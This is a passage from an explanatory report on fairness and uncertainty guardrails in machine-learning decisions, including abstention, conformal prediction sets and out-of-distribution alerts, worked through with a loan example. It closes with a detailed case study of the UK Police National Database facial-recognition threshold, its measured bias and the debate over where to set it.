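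A developer can also set abstention rates directly. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021), the developer chooses the share of each group that gets an automatic answer, and those answers must satisfy demographic parity. The rule that makes the fewest errors under these requirements abstains on a separate band of doubtful scores for each group. The parity requirement determines where each band lies, and its width depends on both parity and the abstention rate. Placing the bands needs no labelled outcomes beyond those used to train the model, because neither requirement depends on whether an answer is right. On a small German credit dataset, abstaining on 1% of cases preserved the original accuracy and made the predictions considerably fairer.

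The constraint covers only automatic answers, so a system can satisfy it without narrowing the gap in final decisions. In the loan example, the model flags 12% of group A and 24% of group B. If the system passed 273 of group B's flagged applicants to reviewers, it would flag 207 of the remaining 1,727, or 12%. But if reviewers refused all 273, group B's refusal rate would still be 24%. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes the withheld cases are treated accurately and fairly.

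A model also has less evidence about small groups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain a small subgroup, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Rabanser and Papernot point out that an operator can also misuse abstention to turn away people it prefers not to serve.

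### When people see the model's uncertainty

A system can give a person a list of possible answers instead of withholding a doubtful answer, with longer lists for harder cases. A method called conformal prediction chooses the lists so that, for example, 90% of them contain the right answer. That figure is an average, so the lists may contain the right answer less often for some groups. The usual fairness remedy is to calibrate the lists separately for each group until the rates are equal.

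Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this remedy on 600 people recruited online. Each person did 50 trials of one task: identifying someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying an occupation from a short biography, or recognising an emotion in a recorded voice. A quarter of the participants worked without help. The rest saw one of three kinds of list. Two kinds came from conformal prediction, one using a single limit for everyone and the other a separate limit for each group.

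Cresswell and colleagues calculated how much the lists improved the odds of a right answer for each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings. They divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the lists helped equally with every group. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with one common limit to the result with separate limits.

| Task and groups | Gap in how often lists were right (percentage points) | Gap in average list length | Largest improvement ÷ smallest |
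|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, women and men | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices, women and men | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Separate limits made the lists almost equally reliable across groups, but made their benefit less equal in all three tasks. When the model is less accurate for a group, the lists for that group have to be longer to include the right answer more often, and longer lists help people less. For photographs of older people, the odds of a right answer were 8% higher with the common limit than without help, but 9% lower with separate limits. Few of the photographs showed older people, so neither difference was statistically significant, and the evidence comes mainly from the agreement between the three tasks.

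Cresswell and colleagues recommend lists of equal average length instead, but their own data include a counterexample. In the biography task, the third kind of list, which did not use conformal prediction, had almost the same average length for women and men. Its ratio was still 1.34, as unequal as with separate limits. A hospital that gives doctors such lists would therefore have to measure the doctors' accuracy for each group of patients.

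### Unequal OOD alerts

An OOD alert can have an acceptable false alarm rate overall and a much higher one in a small group. Suppose 8,000 of the lender's 10,000 applications come from group A and 2,000 from group B. If none of them is novel and the alert flags 5%, all 500 flags are false alarms. The alert could flag 300 applications from group A and 200 from group B, which is 3.75% of one group and 10% of the other.

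Even modest differences between groups can cause this. Suppose most of the training data come from group A, so the alert measures how far one feature lies from group A's average. If the feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the two averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, a limit that flags 3.75% of group A will flag 10% of group B.

Whether the extra alerts harm group B depends on the reviewers. If the alerts are unrelated to repayment, 160 of the 200 flagged applicants in group B would repay. The model would wrongly refuse 24 of them. A reviewer who errs 10% of the time would refuse 16, and one who errs 40% of the time would refuse 64. All 200 would also have to wait for a review. A separate limit for each group would equalise the false alarms, but a looser limit for group B would leave more of its novel applications unflagged.

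Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measure a similar effect in *The Margin Knows the Background*, though for image backgrounds rather than groups of people. They used three models that classify a photograph by comparing it with written labels. They compared two scores for deciding when to abstain: the difference between the two largest logits, and the largest logit alone, which researchers also use as an OOD score. With either score, one threshold applied to every image.

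The system aimed to answer 80% of the bird photographs. When it used the difference between logits as its confidence score, coverage in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage, depending on the model. This score tended to be low when a bird appeared against an unusual background, even if the model had identified the bird correctly. Using the largest logit instead reduced the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate among answered images by about 2 points.

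A second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, gave a different result. The largest logit reduced the shortfall by at most about 4 points, and for one model not at all, while raising the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a score also evens out coverage, because a random score carries no information about groups. For one of the three models, a noisy version of the original score did at least as well as the largest logit on both coverage and errors. A developer who finds a score with more equal coverage should compare it with a noisy version of the original score before adopting it.

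### Confidence and familiarity in one system

Training that makes unfamiliar cases easier to detect can make a system's confidence less reliable. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, the joint test of familiarity and confidence scores described in the first section, Li and colleagues trained two networks on photographs in a hundred categories. They trained one in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. CutMix improved accuracy slightly and made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar, but it made the network's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar photographs.

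To judge both scores together, Li and colleagues calculate two shares:

- correct answers to familiar cases ÷ all cases answered,
- correct answers to familiar cases ÷ all familiar cases.

The F1 score combines the two shares and is high only when both are high. The standard network had the higher F1 score, although it was worse at detecting the digits. The score counts every answer to an unfamiliar case as a mistake, which would be too strict for unusual loan applicants.

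Combining the confidence and out-of-distribution scores into one is simpler than giving each its own threshold, but it can weaken the confidence threshold. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A small statistical model then combined the network's largest softmax probability and entropy with a measure of distance from typical training images. The table shows how well three scores separated right answers from wrong, and how many test images the system could answer when its error rate had to be certified as at most 5% using 1,000 calibration images.

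| Score | AUROC for errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 84.8% |
| Entropy, largest probability and distance | 0.881 | 80.6% |
| Distance alone | 0.822 | – |

With only 250 calibration images, entropy alone could still certify the 5% limit, but neither score that used distance could. Gogulapati tested only one network and one simple distance measure. Every image was of a familiar kind, so the experiment can't show whether distance would have caught novel ones. But the results do give developers a reason to keep a distance score as a separate check instead of combining it with the confidence score.

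Running separate checks also adds work for human reviewers. In the loan example, withholding the 800 applications with raw scores between 0.10 and 0.50 sends reviewers 40 cases a day. The OOD alert described earlier flags 575 applications, or about 29 a day. If the two guardrails flag applications independently, they overlap on about 46, so together they withhold 1,329, or 66 a day. Four reviewers who together can finish 60 cases a day could handle either guardrail alone but not both.

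### The order of the guardrails

A fairness constraint fitted on all cases may not hold for the cases left after abstention. The loan model has the same precision and true positive rate in both groups. Suppose the system withholds the 800 applications with raw scores between 0.10 and 0.50. Of these, 600 come from group A, including 200 defaulters, and 200 from group B, including 80 defaulters. This split is invented, but it fits the earlier totals.

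| | Group A, all | Group A, decided automatically | Group B, all | Group B, decided automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 7,400 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Flagged | 960 | 360 | 480 | 280 |
| Precision | 50% | 78% | 50% | 57% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 47% | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 1.2% | 15% | 8.1% |

The model and its decision threshold have not changed, but the two groups no longer have predictive parity. This is because the system withheld group A's doubtful flags, most of which were mistakes, while half of group B's mistaken flags scored too high to be withheld.

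The order of two guardrails also matters when both act on the same doubtful cases. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), one family of fairness methods changes decisions only in an uncertain band around the decision threshold. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes such a method for software that flags struggling students. Students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 get the favourable prediction if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one if they don't.

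Some fairness methods change decisions in a band around the decision threshold, based on group membership. If a confidence threshold first sends the cases in that band to a person for review, the fairness method has nothing left to change. If the fairness method runs first, it decides those cases automatically and nobody reviews them. With a band around a lender's threshold of 0.25, an applicant from group B who scored 0.27 would get a review if the confidence threshold ran first, but an automatic approval if the fairness method did. The fairness method also has to identify the disadvantaged group correctly. Two of the six fairness tools in *Fairness Theatre* favoured a group that was already better off, because they treated smaller groups as disadvantaged.

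Adding an OOD alert can similarly invalidate a confidence threshold set without it. At 88% coverage, the loan model makes 520 errors in 8,800 automatic decisions, or 5.9%, which satisfies a limit of 6%. Suppose the lender then adds an alert that withholds 440 of those applications, all of which the model would have decided correctly. The 520 errors are now 6.2% of the remaining 8,360 decisions, which is above the limit. The lender can avoid this by running the alert on the calibration set first and choosing the confidence threshold using only the cases that pass.

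Fitting the fairness constraint last, on the cases that remain after both checks, would make it hold for automatic decisions, but reviewers' decisions also affect applicants. Suppose reviewers err on 10% of the 800 withheld applications in each group, at the same rate for applicants who would default and those who would repay. The final false positive rates are then 1.7% in group A and 8.3% in group B. Both are lower than before the lender introduced abstention, and the gap has narrowed from 8.3 to 6.6 percentage points. But a reliable applicant in group B is now about five times as likely to be refused as one in group A, up from just over twice as likely.

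## A deployed case: the face-match threshold in the UK Police National Database

British police can search a national database of custody photographs for a face that matches a picture of an unknown suspect. A similarity threshold determines which faces the software returns. In 2024 police chiefs raised this threshold to reduce bias, then reversed the change a month later because investigators were getting fewer leads. The laboratory that had measured the bias later published its results at several thresholds, so readers can compare a controlled test with what happened in police work.

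### How a search works

UK police forces and other agencies share intelligence through the Police National Database, which has included facial search since 2013. An officer submits a still image, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera. Software from the German company Cognitec compares the face with about 19 million custody images and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the highest-scoring images that meet the face-match threshold, up to a set number. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

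A trained operator looks at the candidates. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. The Home Office therefore classes the results as intelligence, not evidence.

Reviewers see only the candidates that score high enough to pass the face-match threshold. Raising it gives them fewer faces to check, and nobody sees the candidates that fall below it. The lender's confidence threshold, by contrast, sends doubtful cases to a person.

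A similarity score is not a calibrated probability that two pictures show the same person, and the same score can mean something different in another company's software.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The reference database contained about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men, plus one image of each volunteer.

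The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. The true positive rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's reference image left out, so that any face the software returned was a stranger's. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned any face.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the software also returns strangers whenever the person searched for isn't in the database.

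| Threshold | True positive rate, all | Black men | Asian men | False positive rate, all | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

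At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives, but the software missed 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men. At 0.80, it found nearly everyone who was in the database, but the false positive rate varied by group. It was 9.9% for Black women, 5.3% for Asian men, 0.4% for Black men and zero for White men. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

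The software therefore has no single most disadvantaged group. Black men were the most likely to be missed at 0.90, but searches for them rarely produced a false match at 0.80. A missed match mostly harms the victim of the crime, while a false match can harm someone unconnected to the crime by sending the police to their home.

Journalists reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women at some settings. The gap is large, but the figure of 100 is unreliable. White women were a fifth of the volunteers, so their false positive rate of 0.1% probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches. At a threshold of 0.75, where there were many more false matches, the rate for Black women was about 12 times the rate for White women.

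As with OOD alerts, how far an officer can trust a match also depends on how common real cases are. If half of the people the police are looking for are in the database, about 75% of the searches that return anyone at a threshold of 0.70 include the right person. If only a tenth of them are, about 25% do.

### Fewer false matches, but a wider relative gap

A false match puts people in the database at risk, because they may become suspects for resembling the person in the submitted picture. That person loses nothing from a false match. A false candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for.

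The laboratory estimated this by reweighting its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. The table gives the laboratory's results, converted into the number of false top candidates from each group per 100 searches for people who aren't in the database.

| | Share of arrests | No threshold | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4 | 0.5 |
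| Asian men | 7% | 19 | 3.5 |
| Black women | 1% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Black men | 9% | 10 | 2.1 |
| White women | 13% | 16 | 1.8 |
| White men | 69% | 47 | 3.8 |

The threshold reduces false candidates in every group, by a factor of about 12 for White men but between three and four for Black women. Asian men end up with almost as many false candidates as White men, although police arrest nearly ten times as many White men. On these figures, far more Asian men than Black women would come up as false candidates, although Asian men get less attention in accounts of the test.

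The relative gap widens because a higher threshold leaves only the most extreme scores. Suppose the best score a stranger gets follows a bell curve with the same spread in each of two groups, but the average is one standard deviation higher in the second group because the software is worse at telling its members apart. The threshold starts one standard deviation above the first group's average and then rises.

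| Threshold, in standard deviations above the first group's average | False positives, first group | False positives, second group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 34 points | 3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 14 points | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2 points | 17 |

Raising the threshold makes an innocent person in either group less likely to become a suspect, although it makes the system less fair as measured by the ratio. The lower risk to both groups seems a better reason for raising the threshold than the ratio is for not raising it. Group-specific thresholds could equalise the error rates, as they can for loans, but an operator would have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from a picture.

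### What the test could not measure

The test's main limitation is the quality of its photographs. Volunteers' faces were in focus and fully in view, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most faced the camera. Some pictures had uneven lighting, hats or sunglasses, but none resembled a blurred CCTV frame of someone looking away. The laboratory warns that scores for both right and wrong matches can change with image quality, so the police might need a different threshold for poor images.

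The test database was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one, and every additional image is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. If those chances were equal and independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% would rise to about 19% with 19 million images. That estimate is probably too high, because some faces have many lookalikes and account for a large share of the false matches. Even so, the false positive rate of zero at a threshold of 0.90 in the test does not guarantee a rate of zero in the national database.

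The real database is also unlikely to hold equal numbers of each group, and the laboratory notes that the database's make-up can affect which groups get more false positives. The test did not include the operators and officers who review candidates.

According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the national database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software when 5.9 was available. Cognitec told the publication that its later versions were more accurate and much less biased.

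### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, from documents they obtained, that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work that wrong matches were more likely when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

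The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but it also recorded complaints that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

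Neither the council nor the Home Office would disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's summary puts the true positive rate at the police's operational setting above 99%. If that figure comes from the volunteers' photographs, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. In tests at thresholds in that range, at least one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

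The share fell from 56% to 14%, much further than the test would suggest. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of correct matches on the volunteers' photographs. If every potential match had been correct and police images had been as clear as the volunteers', the share would have fallen only to about 52%.

One explanation is that many of the lost matches were strangers, in which case the higher threshold worked as intended. Another is that police images are often so poor that even correct matches get low scores, in which case investigators lost real leads. Both probably contributed, but whether the reversal was justified depends heavily on the proportions, and Wilding and Boffey don't report how many correct matches were lost. The police could estimate that number by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

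### The arguments over the lower threshold

The police have good reasons to want more leads. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without facial recognition and typically minutes with it. It also describes Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police used facial recognition on CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021.

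Defenders of the lower threshold also argue that a false candidate does little harm if two trained people reject it, so they think the software should return many faces and let people decide. According to the police chiefs' documents, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database.

Critics answer that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches waste police resources.

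Human review gives only limited protection against false matches. The software has searched 19 million images for the most similar faces, so even a wrong candidate may look a lot like the suspect. The reviewer also knows that the software proposed the match and may trust it too much as a result, which is known as automation bias.

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe a case in which the review failed. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. He said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Officers held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime.

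The force told Choudhury that bias in the software may have contributed to his arrest. Its spokesperson denied that the arrest was unlawful and said officers had based it on their own visual assessment after the software's match. If so, they repeated the software's mistake instead of correcting it. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest produced another photograph, which the software could also match with a stranger.

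One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that two checks by eye are not enough without other evidence. South Wales Police also paid damages to a Black man it had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match and held for 13 hours.

Other critics object to the secrecy. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, complained that policing could not be left "to mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*.

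### The 2026 inspection

After the laboratory's results came out, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how forces used these searches. In 2025, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the national database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

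The inspectors published their findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes several of them. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence that required further enquiries before they acted. Some did not look for enough corroborating evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. These findings undermine the main defence of the lower threshold, which assumes that people will reliably catch the software's mistakes.

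Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. An automatic check on input quality could stop many such images before the search. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Anyone in those images can still come up as a false candidate.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to 31 March 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, whether right or wrong. That rate is higher than the 56% recorded before the 2024 change, though searches may have been counted differently for the two figures.

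CaraComp reports that police don't always log their use of facial recognition. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that audits by the data protection regulator found lower compliance for searches of stored images than for live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. A force that doesn't record its searches and their results can't work out how many leads it would lose by raising the threshold.

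### A replacement algorithm and a new law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested this algorithm too. In December 2025 the department said it could be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance, and expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, calls the algorithm "without bias" and promises that forces can begin using it in 2027.

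The earlier description is more accurate. A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, especially when a test includes only a few dozen people from each group. With the Cognitec software at 0.85, for example, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, and the laboratory considered the variation between groups too small to be significant. Someone will also have to choose a threshold for the new algorithm, under the same pressure for more leads as in 2024. If forces choose one outside the range where the groups performed alike, the laboratory's result will no longer apply.

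The government also plans to replace what it calls a patchwork of legal requirements. The inspectors had criticised the lack of a comprehensive statutory framework, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. Under the plans, police technologies would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and forces would have to follow a statutory code of practice. If a force broke the rules, a new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop it from using a technology.

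The announcement doesn't mention face-match thresholds. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The new rules are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not laid before Parliament as of 17 November.
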